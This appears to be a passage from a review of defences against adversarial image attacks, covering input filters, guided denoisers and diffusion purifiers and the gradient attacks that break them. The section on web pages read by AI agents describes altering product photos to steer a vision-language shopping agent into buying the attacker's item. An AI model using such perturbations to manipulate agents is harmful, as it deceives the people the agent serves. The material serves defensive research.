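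In *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), Guo and colleagues compared several filters. They tried JPEG compression, cropping and rescaling, using fewer brightness levels, dropping random pixels and filling the gaps smoothly, and rebuilding the image from small patches of clean photographs. Their best defences stopped 60% of attacks by someone who knew the classifier but not the filter. They preferred filters partly because of Kerckhoffs's principle that a system should stay secure when its design is known. They argued that defences built into a particular model fail this test because an attacker can adapt to them, but an attacker can also adapt to a filter.

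Pixel deflection relies on randomness. Prakash, Moran and colleagues (2018), in *Deflecting Adversarial Attacks with Pixel Deflection*, noticed that classifiers barely react when random pixels in a clean image take on the values of their neighbours, and that attackers spread their changes over the whole image instead of concentrating on the object. Their method therefore works as follows:

1. Estimate where the object is, using the network's own activity for its five most likely classes.
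2. Pick a random pixel, usually outside the object, and replace it with another random pixel from a small square around it. Repeat this about 100 times.
3. Break the image down into wavelets, which are small patterns of different sizes, and shrink the amount $v$ of each one towards zero by a threshold $t$:

$$Q(v) = \mathrm{sign}(v)\,\max(0,\ |v| - t).$$

The third step removes the specks that the second step left, along with some of the perturbation. Prakash and colleagues tested the method on images that ResNet-50 classified correctly before the attack. The method, using the majority answer over ten random runs, raised accuracy from 20.0% to 81.5% under the fast gradient sign method and from 4.8% to 98.0% under a stronger many-step attack by Carlini and Wagner. Accuracy on clean images was 98.9%.

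In these tests, attackers had the classifier's weights but didn't know about the defence. Prakash and colleagues knew that attackers could defeat a smooth filter by following the gradient through it, and they relied on their method having no usable gradient. That makes it harder to search for inputs that the defended classifier gets wrong, but it doesn't remove any such inputs.

### Enlarging the image

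In *Image Super-Resolution as a Defense Against Adversarial Attacks* (2019), Mustafa, Khan and colleagues filter the image with wavelets and then double its resolution using a ready-made network for enlarging photographs. They claim the method needs no training, very little tuning, and no knowledge of the classifier or the attack. The network has learned what detailed photographs look like, so they expect it to move an attacked image back to the data manifold.

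The results were better than those of the earlier filters. On 5,000 images that Inception v3, a standard ImageNet classifier, had classified correctly, the defence raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0.8% to 96.0%. But Mustafa and colleagues computed all the perturbations for the undefended classifier. One of the attacks resizes and pads the image at random during the search, so that the perturbation doesn't depend on exact pixel positions. Against this attack, accuracy was only 31.7% with the defence, 21.9% with pixel deflection and 1.3% with JPEG compression, even though the attack wasn't aimed at any of them.

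To check whether enlarging attacked images returns them to the manifold of natural images, one study trained a network to tell clean images from attacked ones, with 99.6% accuracy. The network labelled about 91% of the enlarged attacked images as clean. This shows that the patterns the network had learned to recognise were mostly gone, but an image without those patterns can still lie off the manifold.

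Much of the protection probably comes instead from enlarging the perturbation, which the attacker designed for the original scale. In a simpler experiment in the same paper, Mustafa and colleagues doubled the resolution of a separate set of 1,000 images by copying the nearest pixel, which adds no detail and removes none of the perturbation. This alone raised accuracy under Carlini and Wagner's attack from 0.3% to 82.5%. An attacker who knows about the enlargement can design the perturbation for the new scale.

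Their own tests of informed attackers support the same conclusion. Under a many-step attack with a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 90.1% when the attacker didn't know about the defence and 30.7% when he did. They present the drop as a sign that the defence doesn't mask gradients. It also suggests that most of the apparent robustness depended on the attacker not knowing about the defence.

They report that attacks designed for random filters and filters without gradients lowered accuracy by only 8.9% at a budget of 8/255, which is most naturally read as leaving it above 80%. But in an earlier test, a single informed step with a budget of 5/255 cut accuracy to 49.5%. A many-step attack with a larger budget should do at least as well, so the search in the later test was probably not working properly.

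A few months after the super-resolution defence, Mustafa proposed the prototype conformity loss, which separates the classes in feature space. The two methods act at opposite ends of the network, and both lost most of their measured robustness when tested against better attacks.

### A denoiser guided by the classifier

The filters described so far are designed to restore the picture's appearance. In *Defense against Adversarial Attacks Using High-Level Representation Guided Denoiser*, Liao, Liang and colleagues (2017) tested whether this is enough to defend a classifier. They left Inception v3 unchanged and trained denoisers on 210,000 attacked versions of 30,000 photographs.

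Their first two denoisers learned to match the original image pixel by pixel. One was an autoencoder with a narrow middle layer, which loses fine detail. The other was a U-net, whose extra connections carry that detail past the narrow layer. The table gives the average remaining pixel error and the classifier's accuracy. The attackers knew the classifier but not the denoiser. Perturbation budgets are on the 0 to 255 scale.

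| Denoiser | Clean: error | Clean: accuracy | Budget 4: error | Budget 4: accuracy | Budget 16: error | Budget 16: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 76.7% | 0.0177 | 14.5% | 0.0437 | 14.4% |
| Autoencoder | 0.0360 | 58.3% | 0.0359 | 51.4% | 0.0360 | 36.7% |
| U-net | 0.0150 | 75.3% | 0.0140 | 20.0% | 0.0164 | 13.8% |

At a budget of 4, the U-net's images were much closer to the originals than the autoencoder's, but the classifier did far worse on them. At a budget of 16, the U-net removed 62% of the pixel error, but accuracy was no better than with no denoiser.

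On clean images, the U-net introduced an error of 0.0150, and accuracy was still 75.3%. It left slightly less error in the images attacked at a budget of 4, but accuracy on those was 55 points lower. The direction of the error therefore matters much more than its size, and training a denoiser on pixel error does not favour one direction over another.

Liao and colleagues then followed the error through the network. For each layer $l$, with features $f_l$, they measured the relative difference between the original image $x$ and the denoised image $\hat{x}$:

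$$E_l = \frac{\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|}{\|f_l(x)\|}.$$

Liao and colleagues averaged this over 30 attacked images. The U-net had greatly reduced the error in the pixels, but the remaining error grew from layer to layer. By the top layer it was close to the error for attacked images without denoising, and far above the error for images with random noise. They call this the error amplification effect. It is the effect described by the earlier calculation, measured in a real network, and it is good evidence that the design of a filter has to account for how the classifier responds to the error the filter leaves.

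Their solution was to keep the U-net but train it on a different loss,

$$\|f_l(\hat{x}) - f_l(x)\|,$$

where $l$ is a layer near the end of the classifier. Using the logits, the class scores before the network turns them into probabilities, accuracy rose to 75.2% at a budget of 4 and 69.2% at a budget of 16. Accuracy on clean images was 76.2%, only half a point lower than without a denoiser. For comparison, a version of Inception v3 trained on attacks against several networks scored 69.8% and 58.0%.

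The guided denoiser made classification more robust, but its images had more pixel noise than the attacked images it started from. It tended to subtract more than the whole perturbation, and it also added patterns that pushed the classifier back towards the right answer. Liao and colleagues describe it as an "anti-adversarial transformer" for this reason.

Liao and colleagues found that a denoiser trained on Inception's logits also protected a ResNet. At a perturbation budget of 16, it raised the ResNet's accuracy from 38.4% to 71.7%, almost as high as the 72.9% from a denoiser trained on the ResNet itself. They had computed the perturbations on Inception, so this was an easier test than a direct attack on the ResNet. Still, the denoiser had evidently learned something about patterns that both networks respond to. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that image perturbations transfer well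 between networks whose internal features differ.

The guided denoiser changes only the input, but it learned what to change from the classifier's responses. A version of it won a 2017 competition with 107 teams, in which the organisers ran every team's attacks against every defence. However, Liao and colleagues concede in a footnote that their "white-box" attacks would be better called oblivious, because the attacker didn't know about the denoiser.

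### Attacking the whole system

Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, re-tested pixel deflection and the guided denoiser on ImageNet. With a perturbation budget of 4/255, they reduced accuracy to 0% under both defences. They could also make the classifier output a label of their choice in 97% of cases for pixel deflection and in every case for the guided denoiser.

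Attacking the guided denoiser required no special technique. It is an ordinary neural network, so gradients pass through it, and Athalye and Carlini ran standard PGD on the denoiser and classifier together. Training on the logits had taught the denoiser to cancel perturbations like those in its training set, but new ones fooled the combined system as easily as ever. Taking account of the features was clearly better than cleaning the pixels, but it wasn't enough, because the training never included attacks on the combined system. Liao and colleagues had suggested, as future work, generating new attacks during training.

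Other filters block the gradient, either because they round and select values or because they act at random. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) explains how attackers bypass both obstacles.

Rounding turns a slope into a staircase. Suppose a filter rounds each pixel value to the nearest 0.1 and the classifier's score rises by 5 for every unit of that pixel. The slope of the combined system is zero almost everywhere, so the gradient suggests that moving the pixel does nothing. But moving it by 0.1 changes the rounded value by 0.1 and the score by 0.5, just as it would without the filter. The attacker can therefore run the real filter to see what the classifier receives, and ignore the filter when working out which way to move:

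$$\nabla_x f(T(x)) \approx \nabla_u f(u)\Big|_{u=T(x)}.$$

An attacker can ignore the filter when computing gradients because a useful filter must leave most of the image unchanged, so $T(x)$ stays close to $x$. Each step is slightly wrong, but the errors largely average out over many steps. If this approximation is too inaccurate, the attacker can instead compute gradients through a smooth function that resembles the filter.

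With a random filter, a perturbation may succeed for one draw and fail for the next. The attacker then looks for one that works on average, and uses the fact that the gradient of an average is the average of the gradients:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_T\big[f(T(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_T\big[\nabla_x f(T(x))\big].$$

At each step, the attacker randomly draws several versions of the filter, computes the gradient for each, and uses the average gradient to update the image. The attacker needs to know how the defender draws the filter, but not which version will be drawn.

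With these two methods, Athalye and colleagues defeated all five filters proposed by Guo and colleagues. Accuracy for the strongest filter fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget in the original tests. They also re-tested a defence by Xie and colleagues that resizes and pads each image at random. Its designers had reported 32.8% accuracy against an attack that used a small fixed set of resizings, and had dismissed a search over many more as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues instead averaged over new random resizings and paddings, which reduced accuracy to 0.0% even when they counted an attack as successful only if it worked ten times out of ten.

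Buckman and colleagues based thermometer encoding on Goodfellow's linear account. If networks are fragile because they respond linearly to each pixel, breaking up that linear response should help. The encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros, and the network is trained on these rows. On CIFAR-10, at a perturbation budget of 0.031, they reported an accuracy of 50%, or 80% with adversarial training. Attacks by Athalye and colleagues reduced these figures to 0% and 30%. Adversarial training without the encoding kept 47%, so adding the encoding had made the network less robust. The jumps in the encoding probably weakened the attack used in training, as with k-winners-take-all networks.

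Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from one 2018 conference. Seven relied on hiding or scrambling the gradient, and the team defeated six of these completely and one partly. The other two performed as claimed, and both trained the classifier on perturbed images.

### Does the attacker need to know so much?

Liao and colleagues argue that attackers seldom have full access to a real system, so defences against less informed attackers are more useful. Athalye and Carlini reply that defences which fail against fully informed attackers tend to fail against less informed ones too.

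In *Beware the Black-Box*, Mahmood, van Dijk and Gurevin (2020) tested nine later defences, six of which transform the input, against an attacker who can't see the weights. The attacker sends training images to the defended system and trains a substitute network on its answers, so that the substitute imitates the filter and the classifier together. He then attacks the substitute and hopes that the same perturbations fool the defended system. Seven of the nine defences improved on an undefended network by less than 25%, so at least four of the six that transform the input gave little protection. Keeping the weights secret therefore helps less than one might hope if an attacker can query the system.

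*Improving White-box Robustness of Pre-processing Defenses via Joint Adversarial Training* (2021) reports that denoisers can make an adversarially trained classifier less robust to attacks on the full system. The denoised images were farther from the originals than the attacked images were, with an average sum of absolute differences of 18.68 compared with 7.51. The paper's remedy is to train the denoiser on attacks against the full system, which amounts to adversarial training of the filter.

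Filters strong enough to destroy most perturbations usually also damage the image, as the autoencoder did in Liao and colleagues' tests. Designers often compensate by retraining the classifier on filtered images. *Stochastic Security* (2020) compares this retraining to adversarial training, with the filter's distortions in place of an attacker's. The paper says that removing attacks with a filter while leaving an ordinary classifier accurate had "universally proven elusive", and presents its own generative method as the first exception.

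### Large changes of style

All these filters are designed for attacks that consist of faint noise. In *Towards Feature Space Adversarial Attack*, Xu, Tao and colleagues (2020) instead searched for attacks that change an image's style, for example by strengthening its colours or softening its outlines.

They pass the image through the first layers of VGG-19, a standard image network, which produces many channels of features. The pattern within a channel mostly describes what is in the picture, while the channel's mean and spread describe its style. For a channel $B$ with mean $\mu$, the attack replaces the features with

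$$e^{a}(B - \mu) + e^{b}\mu,$$

and searches for the values of $a$ and $b$ in every channel that cause an error. In the standard setting, neither the spread nor the mean can change by more than a factor of 1.5. A second network, which has learned from pairs of images of the same class, turns the altered features back into a picture.

The attack was effective against networks built to withstand small pixel changes:

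| Defence | Collection | Clean | PGD | Style attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training (Mądry and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 77.84% | 41.43% | 7.05% |
| TRADES | CIFAR-10 | 84.97% | 54.02% | 8.64% |
| Pixel-DP | CIFAR-10 | 44.3% | 30.7% | 0.0% |
| Feature denoising | ImageNet | 51.25% | 12.50% | 1.25% |

Passing images through the second network without altering their style hardly changed the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' network, so the decoding isn't the cause. People asked to pick the more realistic of an original image and its altered version chose the altered one 41.9% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if they couldn't tell the difference.

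The result makes the robustness of those defences less valuable but doesn't refute them, because the changes are far larger than the perturbation limits their designers assumed. Xu and colleagues didn't test image filters, but a filter designed to detect faint noise would presumably remove little from a picture with richer colours.

The style attack changes the pixels much more than PGD does but moves the features about the same distance. The features therefore change less per unit of pixel change, yet the label still flips. A network with no near-discontinuities could have this weakness if it gave too much weight to style. In a preliminary trial, training on style attacks lowered their success rate by 27% but did not protect against PGD, and training on PGD did not protect against style attacks.

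### Filters that cannot amplify

Gu and Rigazio's autoencoder made matters worse by adding its own steepness. A contractive filter can't do this because its Lipschitz constant is below 1, so any two different images are closer together after filtering than before. *Provably Contractive and High-Quality Denoisers for Convergent Restoration* (Shukla and Nair, 2026) shows how to build a contractive filter that still denoises well.

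Their network has 30 layers. Each layer mixes the current estimate of the picture with the noisy original, shrinks the fine wavelet coefficients towards zero, and applies a convolution, which is a weighted sum over neighbouring pixels. They calculate exactly how much the convolution can amplify any change in its input, and scale the convolution to keep that amplification within a limit. If every layer is contractive, the whole network is contractive too.

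The guarantee lowers picture quality moderately. On a standard set of colour photographs with light noise, the denoiser scored 32.74 decibels on a logarithmic measure of closeness to the original. An earlier denoiser with a similar guarantee scored 30.12, and Restormer, a strong network without one, scored 33.85. The denoiser's squared error was about 29% larger than Restormer's.

Shukla and Nair designed the network to restore blurred or low-resolution pictures, where contraction ensures that a repeated procedure converges. They didn't test it with a classifier. As written, their proof doesn't fully cover attacks, because it holds the noisy original fixed and bounds only the response to changes in the current estimate, whereas an attacker would change the original as well.

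Even a fully contractive filter wouldn't make a steep classifier robust. If the filter has Lipschitz constant $L_T$ and the classifier $L_f$, then

$$\|f(T(x+\delta)) - f(T(x))\| \le L_f\, L_T\, \|\delta\|.$$

The classifier from the first calculation has a steepness of 20 and a lead of 2, and the attacker has a budget of 0.5. A filter with $L_T = 0.9$ guarantees only that the lead changes by no more than 9, so the label could still change. To guarantee the label, $L_T$ would have to be below 0.2. Such a filter brings all images at least five times closer together, including those of different classes. Fading every image to a tenth of its contrast would meet the condition, but it would shrink the evidence for the right class as much as it shrinks the perturbation.

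A contractive filter is useful in front of a classifier whose steepness is limited, because it guarantees that filtering does no harm. In front of an ordinary classifier, a filter must shrink changes in the directions an attacker uses while preserving the differences between photographs of different things. Purification with diffusion models, which have learned in detail what photographs look like, is a more ambitious attempt to do this.

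## Trials of purification with generative models

If a purifier could always turn an attacked image back into a natural image of the right class, the defender wouldn't need to know anything about the classifier's features. The impressive first results for diffusion models depended heavily on being tested with attacks that used inaccurate gradients.

### Projecting onto the data manifold

One kind of purifier is designed to approximate the ideal that Fawzi and colleagues analysed. It searches for the random numbers $z$ from which a generator $G$ makes the image closest to the input, and passes $G(z)$ to the classifier instead. Jang, Jha and Jha (2019), in *On the Need for Topology-Aware Generative Models for Manifold-Based Defenses*, explain why this should work. If the natural images of each class lie on their own manifold and the classifier separates these manifolds perfectly, then every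 misclassified point lies off the manifolds, and moving it to the nearest point on one of them should correct the label.

Real classifiers don't separate the classes perfectly. The CIFAR-10 classifier in most of the trials below gets about 5% of clean images wrong, so its decision boundary passes through the manifold of natural images. Projection onto the manifold can't correct adversarial examples that already lie on it, like those Gilmer and colleagues found on their sphere.

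The generator can add errors of its own. Its random numbers usually come from a single Gaussian, so the images it can produce form one connected set, including a continuous path of images between any two classes. Suppose the inputs are single numbers, class A fills the range from −2 to −1, class B fills the range from 1 to 2, and the classifier switches from A to B at −0.5. An attacker moves a point from −1 to −0.4. A correct projection would return it to −1, but a generator that covers everything from −2 to 2 can produce −0.4 exactly, so projection leaves the point unchanged and the classifier outputs B.

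Jang and colleagues state a theorem of this kind for noisy data. They claim that if the generator draws on fewer Gaussians than the data have separate pieces, the dense regions of the generated data will have the wrong number of pieces. This is too strong as stated, because noise gives the data a small positive density even in the gap, and in one dimension a continuous function can always turn a single Gaussian into exactly such a distribution. The function only has to be very steep where it crosses the gap, so that samples rarely land there. But the projection step searches everything the generator can produce, however rarely, so the bridge across the gap still causes errors.

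### Adding noise and taking it away

In DiffPure, Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, avoid this search. A diffusion model learns to turn noise into images by removing a little noise at a time, and DiffPure uses only the last part of that process:

1. Choose a noise level $t^*$ between 0 (no noise) and 1 (pure noise).
2. Mix the attacked image $x_a$ with Gaussian noise $\varepsilon$ to get $\sqrt{\alpha}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,\varepsilon$, where $\alpha$ falls from 1 towards 0 as $t^*$ rises.
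3. Run the diffusion model from $t^*$ back to 0, removing the noise step by step and adding a little fresh noise at each step.
4. Give the result to the unmodified classifier.

The choice of $t^*$ is a compromise, because noise that hides the perturbation also hides the picture. On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^*$ = 0.1. With the usual noise schedule, the image then keeps 95% of its contrast, and the noise has a standard deviation of about 41 on the 0 to 255 scale, five times the usual perturbation limit of 8. This noise hides the change to any single pixel value but not the perturbation as a whole. If the perturbation changes all 3,072 pixel values by 8, its length after mixing is about 420, ten times the noise's standard deviation in that direction. Making the two equal would require a $t^*$ of about 0.5, where the image keeps only 28% of its contrast. At practical noise levels,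 the denoising steps therefore have to remove much of the perturbation.

Two theorems by Nie and colleagues describe the compromise but don't resolve it. The first proves that the distributions of clean and attacked images move steadily closer as noise is added, but it doesn't establish how close they are at a given $t^*$. The second bounds the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound contains the full length of the perturbation plus two terms that grow with $t^*$, so it can't show that purification brings an attacked image closer to the original.

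In the experiments, accuracy on clean images fell steadily as the noise level $t^*$ increased, while robust accuracy rose and then fell. The best $t^*$ was 0.075 for max-norm attacks, 0.1 for Euclidean attacks and 0.15 for attacks that shift pixels slightly sideways.

DiffPure's original results were better than those of adversarial training. On CIFAR-10, with a budget of 8/255, it had 70.6% accuracy under AutoAttack, compared with 65.2% for the best adversarially trained network of the same architecture without extra data. On ImageNet, with a budget of 4/255 and a ResNet-50, it had 40.9%, compared with 37.9%. DiffPure also seemed to work against any kind of attack. A network trained on max-norm attacks kept 49.0% accuracy against them, but only 19.2% against Euclidean attacks and 4.8% against pixel shifts. DiffPure kept 70.0%, 70.9% and 55.0% respectively.

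### Attacks with the wrong gradients

Attacking DiffPure properly requires the gradient through every denoising step, but storing all the intermediate results takes more memory than a graphics card has. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which solves a second equation to reconstruct those results instead of storing them. The method is exact in theory, but in practice the solver makes numerical errors.

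*Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (Lee and Kim, 2023) replaced the adjoint method with a simpler approximation. A diffusion model can remove the same amount of noise in fewer, larger steps, so Lee and Kim computed gradients directly through a shortened version of the purifier and tested the resulting images on the full one. Their PGD attack took 200 steps and averaged the gradient over 20 random draws at each step. The table gives DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, and its first figure comes from the original paper.

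| Gradients | AutoAttack | PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Adjoint method | 70.6% | 74.4% |
| Direct, through a shortened purifier | 63.6% | 46.8% |

Better gradients lowered the accuracy under PGD by more than 27 points. The choice of attack also mattered, since even with direct gradients AutoAttack overestimated robustness by 17 points. AutoAttack is a good minimal test for ordinary networks but apparently not for randomised ones.

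Some earlier purifiers were tested only against BPDA, Athalye and colleagues' shortcut, which runs the real filter but ignores it when computing gradients. Lee and Kim's tests of GDMP, a diffusion purifier that steers the denoised image back towards the input, show that relying on BPDA alone can badly mislead a designer.

| Steering towards the input | Clean | BPDA | PGD, direct gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
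| None | 87.7% | 75.2% | 38.4% |
| By pixel error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| By structural similarity | 93.8% | 74.0% | 6.9% |

With direct gradients, every gain in clean accuracy comes with a large loss of robustness, because whatever keeps the picture close to the input also preserves the perturbation. Under BPDA the three versions look equally robust, so steering appears to improve clean accuracy without this loss.

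Du, Hill and Cai (2026) computed the exact gradient in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*. They save only the image and the random noise at each purification step, then recompute one step at a time during the backward pass. This roughly doubles the running time but keeps memory use constant. On 510 CIFAR-10 images, DiffPure's accuracy was 41.8% under PGD, compared with 86.1% under BPDA. On 100 ImageNet photographs at 4/255, it was 22% with a ResNet-50.

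The corrected figures for CIFAR-10 agree fairly well. The full-gradient attack in *ADBM* (2024) reduced DiffPure to 45.8%. Lee and Kim's 46.8% comes from 512 images, so chance alone could explain a five-point difference from Du and colleagues' result.

Du and colleagues also tested the energy-based purifier that *Stochastic Security* presented as the first exception to the failure of filters. It takes 1,500 small random steps from the input towards images that its model rates as more natural. The original test used BPDA because ordinary gradient computation ran out of memory after 150 steps, and it gave an accuracy of 54.9%. Du's team, which included one of the purifier's designers, had to retrain it with smoother units to get usable gradients. The retrained version had an accuracy of 49.8% under BPDA, close to the original, but only 6.1% with exact gradients.

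Some papers still use approximate gradients. *NADD* (2026) uses the adjoint method where it can't compute full gradients, and *PurSAMERE* (2026) uses BPDA to test a deterministic purifier. Given the 44-point gap for DiffPure, results from approximate gradients aren't comparable with those from exact gradients.

### Too few random draws

A purifier's randomness can make the defence look stronger or weaker than it is. An attacker who computes the gradient from a single random draw may follow a direction that works only for that draw, so the attack fails and the defence looks too strong. The defence looks too weak if the tester counts an attack as successful at the first wrong answer. For example, if the purifier gets an image right 95% of the time and the tester checks it once at each of 100 steps, there is a 99.4% chance of at least one wrong answer even if the attack has no effect.

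Du and colleagues found signs of this second mistake in *DiffAttack* (2023), which presented an attack on diffusion purifiers and reported reducing DiffPure's accuracy to 46.9%. When they ran the attack and averaged 50 purifications of each final image, accuracy was 61.6%. They also repeated their own attack three times on the same 60 images. Accuracy was 48.3%, 56.7% and 58.3% with one purification per image, and 55.0%, 56.7% and 58.3% with 50.

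It's less clear how much real protection the randomness gives. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) argues that it is the main source of these purifiers' robustness. Nie and colleagues found that removing the fresh noise from the denoising steps cut accuracy from 70.6% to 39.9%, but their attack used adjoint gradients. When Lee and Kim attacked with direct gradients at $t^*$ = 0.1, accuracy was 44.8% with fresh noise and 37.2% without it, and at 0.2 the fresh noise gave no advantage. Most of the original 31-point advantage therefore probably came from the weaker attack. Every version kept the random noise added at the start, so these comparisons don't show what that noise contributes.

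### Repairing one neighbourhood at a time

Ho and Vasconcelos (2022), in *DISCO*, argue that a purifier should only need to model small patches of natural images rather than whole images, because an imperceptible attack leaves a picture's overall structure intact. DISCO computes 64 features for every pixel. A small network then predicts the clean colour at each location from the features in the surrounding 3 × 3 neighbourhood. They trained DISCO, which has only 1.6 million parameters, on 50,000 pairs of clean and attacked images to minimise the error in the predicted colours.

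Ho and Vasconcelos reported that DISCO scored 85.6% on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack, 19 points above the best adversarially trained network in their comparison. The comparison was unfair because the attack on DISCO targeted only the classifier, while the attacks on the other networks targeted the complete defence. When they used BPDA to simulate an attacker who knew about DISCO, accuracy was about 47% with one pass and 57.8% with five.

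Ho and Vasconcelos argued that repeated passes through DISCO favour the defender because each pass increases the memory an attacker needs. This is only a practical obstacle, and Du and colleagues' method removes most of it. DISCO is also an ordinary network with no randomness, so an attacker doesn't need BPDA. Lee and Kim computed the gradient directly and reduced DISCO's accuracy to 0.0%. Ho and Vasconcelos's evaluation was faulty, and the defence itself failed in the same way as Liao and colleagues' guided denoiser.

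### Compression that invents detail

Modern compression networks can fill in details that they have discarded. For example, a network might store only the fact that part of a picture shows leaves, then draw plausible leaves when it reconstructs the picture. *Keep It Real* (Räber, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) examines whether this realism makes compression a better defence. It measures realism by how closely the reconstructed images as a group resemble natural ones, and distortion by how much each reconstruction differs from its original.

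Their best experiment puts CRDR, a compression network with an adjustable level of realism, in front of a ResNet-50 for ImageNet. The table gives the accuracy when PGD attacks the whole system, compression network included.

| Realism | Clean | 4/255, 10 steps | 4/255, 400 steps | 8/255, 10 steps | 8/255, 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 46.1% | 16.2% | 7.7% | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| High | 62.0% | 36.1% | 19.2% | 24.4% | 6.5% |

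Realism clearly helps beyond improving clean accuracy. After 400 attack steps at 4/255, the high-realism version correctly classified 31% of the images it got right without an attack, compared with 17% for the low-realism version. But most of the paper's main results come from 10-step attacks, and longer attacks removed nearly half of the accuracy left after 10 steps at 4/255 and almost three quarters at 8/255.

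Another compression network, Hyperprior, illustrates gradient masking. It kept 79% accuracy under 400 steps of PGD at 8/255. The attack did no worse when Räber and colleagues replaced Hyperprior's gradient with random numbers, so the true gradient had been useless to the attack. When they took gradients from a second network trained to imitate Hyperprior, accuracy fell to 0.02%. By contrast, attacks that used CRDR's true gradients were the strongest or nearly the strongest against it, which suggests that its remaining robustness is mostly real.

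### One attack against many purifiers

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, tested whether keeping the choice of purifier secret helps a defender. They attacked one diffusion purifier using plain PGD with gradients averaged over random draws, then tried the resulting images on eight others, including a mean filter, JPEG compression and DiffPure. The attacker had no access to the other purifiers, even to query them. To avoid counting ordinary mistakes, they used only images that every system classified correctly before the attack. With a budget of 4/255, an average of 80.4% of the attacks succeeded.

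All the systems shared one classifier, and the attacker had its weights. Wang and colleagues chose this setup to isolate the effect of the purifier. They point out that a shared classifier doesn't guarantee transfer, since attacks built on weak purifiers did poorly against diffusion models. The likely explanation is that a perturbation that survives heavy noise and denoising will survive most other purifiers too. If so, a defender who switches purifiers at random would gain little.

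Smooth changes are especially hard to remove. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak, an attack that uses only low-frequency patterns, reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0.0% against two standard diffusion purifiers. DiffBreak limits a perceptual measure of difference rather than the change to each pixel, so this result isn't comparable with those at 8/255. It still undermines the idea that a purifier trained only on natural images will work against any attack.

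### Web pages read by AI agents

*Agentic-Level Adversarial Purification* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested purifiers on an AI agent that shops online. The agent, built on the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B, looks at a page with five products and picks the one it has been told to buy. An attacker who sells one of the other products alters its photograph so that the agent picks it instead. The perturbation budget is 64/255, which is large enough to be visible, but people could still recognise the products.

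Diffusion purifiers for photographs usually resize the input to 256 × 256 pixels, which makes small print unreadable. In a separate task, where the agent answered questions about text in photographs, resizing lowered clean accuracy by 35.7 points. Lin and colleagues instead cut the picture into overlapping tiles and purified each at full resolution, which lowered clean accuracy by 4.0 points.

They then compared an attacker who didn't know about the purifier with one who attacked through it. Their main purifier, DC-4, adds more noise in the areas that the model attends to most and removes it in four steps. The table gives results for 60 shop pages.

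| Defence | Clean accuracy lost (points) | Accuracy, unaware attacker | Accuracy, informed attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG, quality 60 | 3.0 | 40.0% | 8.3% |
| Diffusion, same noise everywhere | 4.0 | 85.0% | 50.8% |
| DC-4 | 3.0 | 87.5% | 57.5% |
| DC-4 with stronger background noise | 5.3 | 89.2% | 80.8% |

Against an informed attacker, JPEG compression left the agent less accurate than choosing at random, which would be right 20% of the time. The diffusion purifiers did much better, but the last column is probably too favourable to them, because the informed attack took 60 steps and averaged over only two random draws at each, a tenth as many as Lee and Kim used. With 60 pages, the figures are also uncertain by about 10 points either way.

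The experiment also showed that purifying only part of the page doesn't avoid the compromise over noise, because the attacker alters the same pixels that the agent needs to read. Lin and colleagues found that purifying just the product photographs reduced clean accuracy as much as purifying the whole page, while purifying everything else barely reduced it. Estimating the attack's strength from the image didn't help either, because the estimator treated a smooth, visible perturbation as ordinary content.

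### Comparison with adversarial training

The next table gives results for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, mostly with the same classifier architecture. The third column shows the results a designer relying on BPDA would have obtained. The figures for DiffPure and the energy-based purifier are from Du and colleagues, and the others are from Lee and Kim or the defences' designers.

| Defence | Clean | BPDA | PGD through the purifier |
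|---|---|---|---|
| DISCO | 89.3% | 47.2% | 0.0% |
| Energy-based purifier | 84.5% | 49.8% | 6.1% |
| GDMP, steered by pixel error | 90.0% | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DiffPure | 93.3% | 86.1% | 41.8% |
| Eight rounds of diffusion | 90.2% | 88.4% | 55.8% |
| Adversarial training, no purifier | 87.5% | – | 66.0% |

Faulty evaluation inflated every purifier's result. Corrected tests show that DISCO and the energy-based purifier hardly work against an informed attacker. DiffPure does work, since the same classifier without it scores about 0% under attack, but it protects far fewer images than the original paper reported.

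Lee and Kim designed the eight-round purifier themselves. It starts with small amounts of noise and adds more in later rounds. Its 55.8% may be too high, as Räber and colleagues point out, because Lee and Kim tested it only with the shortened gradients they had developed for earlier purifiers. In a small test on ImageNet at 8/255, Räber and colleagues reduced its accuracy to about 20%.

On ImageNet at 4/255, the scores that make purification look competitive come from short attacks. In Lee and Kim's 20-step tests, an adversarially trained ResNet-50 scored 39.1%, DiffPure 38.7% and the eight-round purifier 42.2%. The exact-gradient attack later reduced DiffPure to 22%, while the adversarially trained network still scored 37.9% under AutoAttack. CRDR scored 35.9% after 10 steps but only 19.2% after 400.

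Purification preserves accuracy on clean images better than adversarial training. On ImageNet, DiffPure classified 71.5% of clean images correctly, compared with 63.9% for the adversarially trained network. Purification may also be better against unfamiliar types of attack, although the original evidence relied on adjoint gradients and is probably too optimistic.

The most robust purifiers also take the most computing time. On CIFAR-10, the eight-round version uses 470 denoising steps and repeats this ten times, so it runs the diffusion network 4,700 times to classify one small picture. Räber and colleagues measured over an hour for 100 ImageNet photographs, compared with 1.5 seconds for CRDR and half a second for the classifier alone. Adversarial training takes longer than ordinary training but adds no computing time when the network is used. Fewer steps can be enough for some tasks. On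 the shopping pages, DC-4 took about a second per draw and did about as well against unaware attackers as a 200-step version that took 46 seconds.

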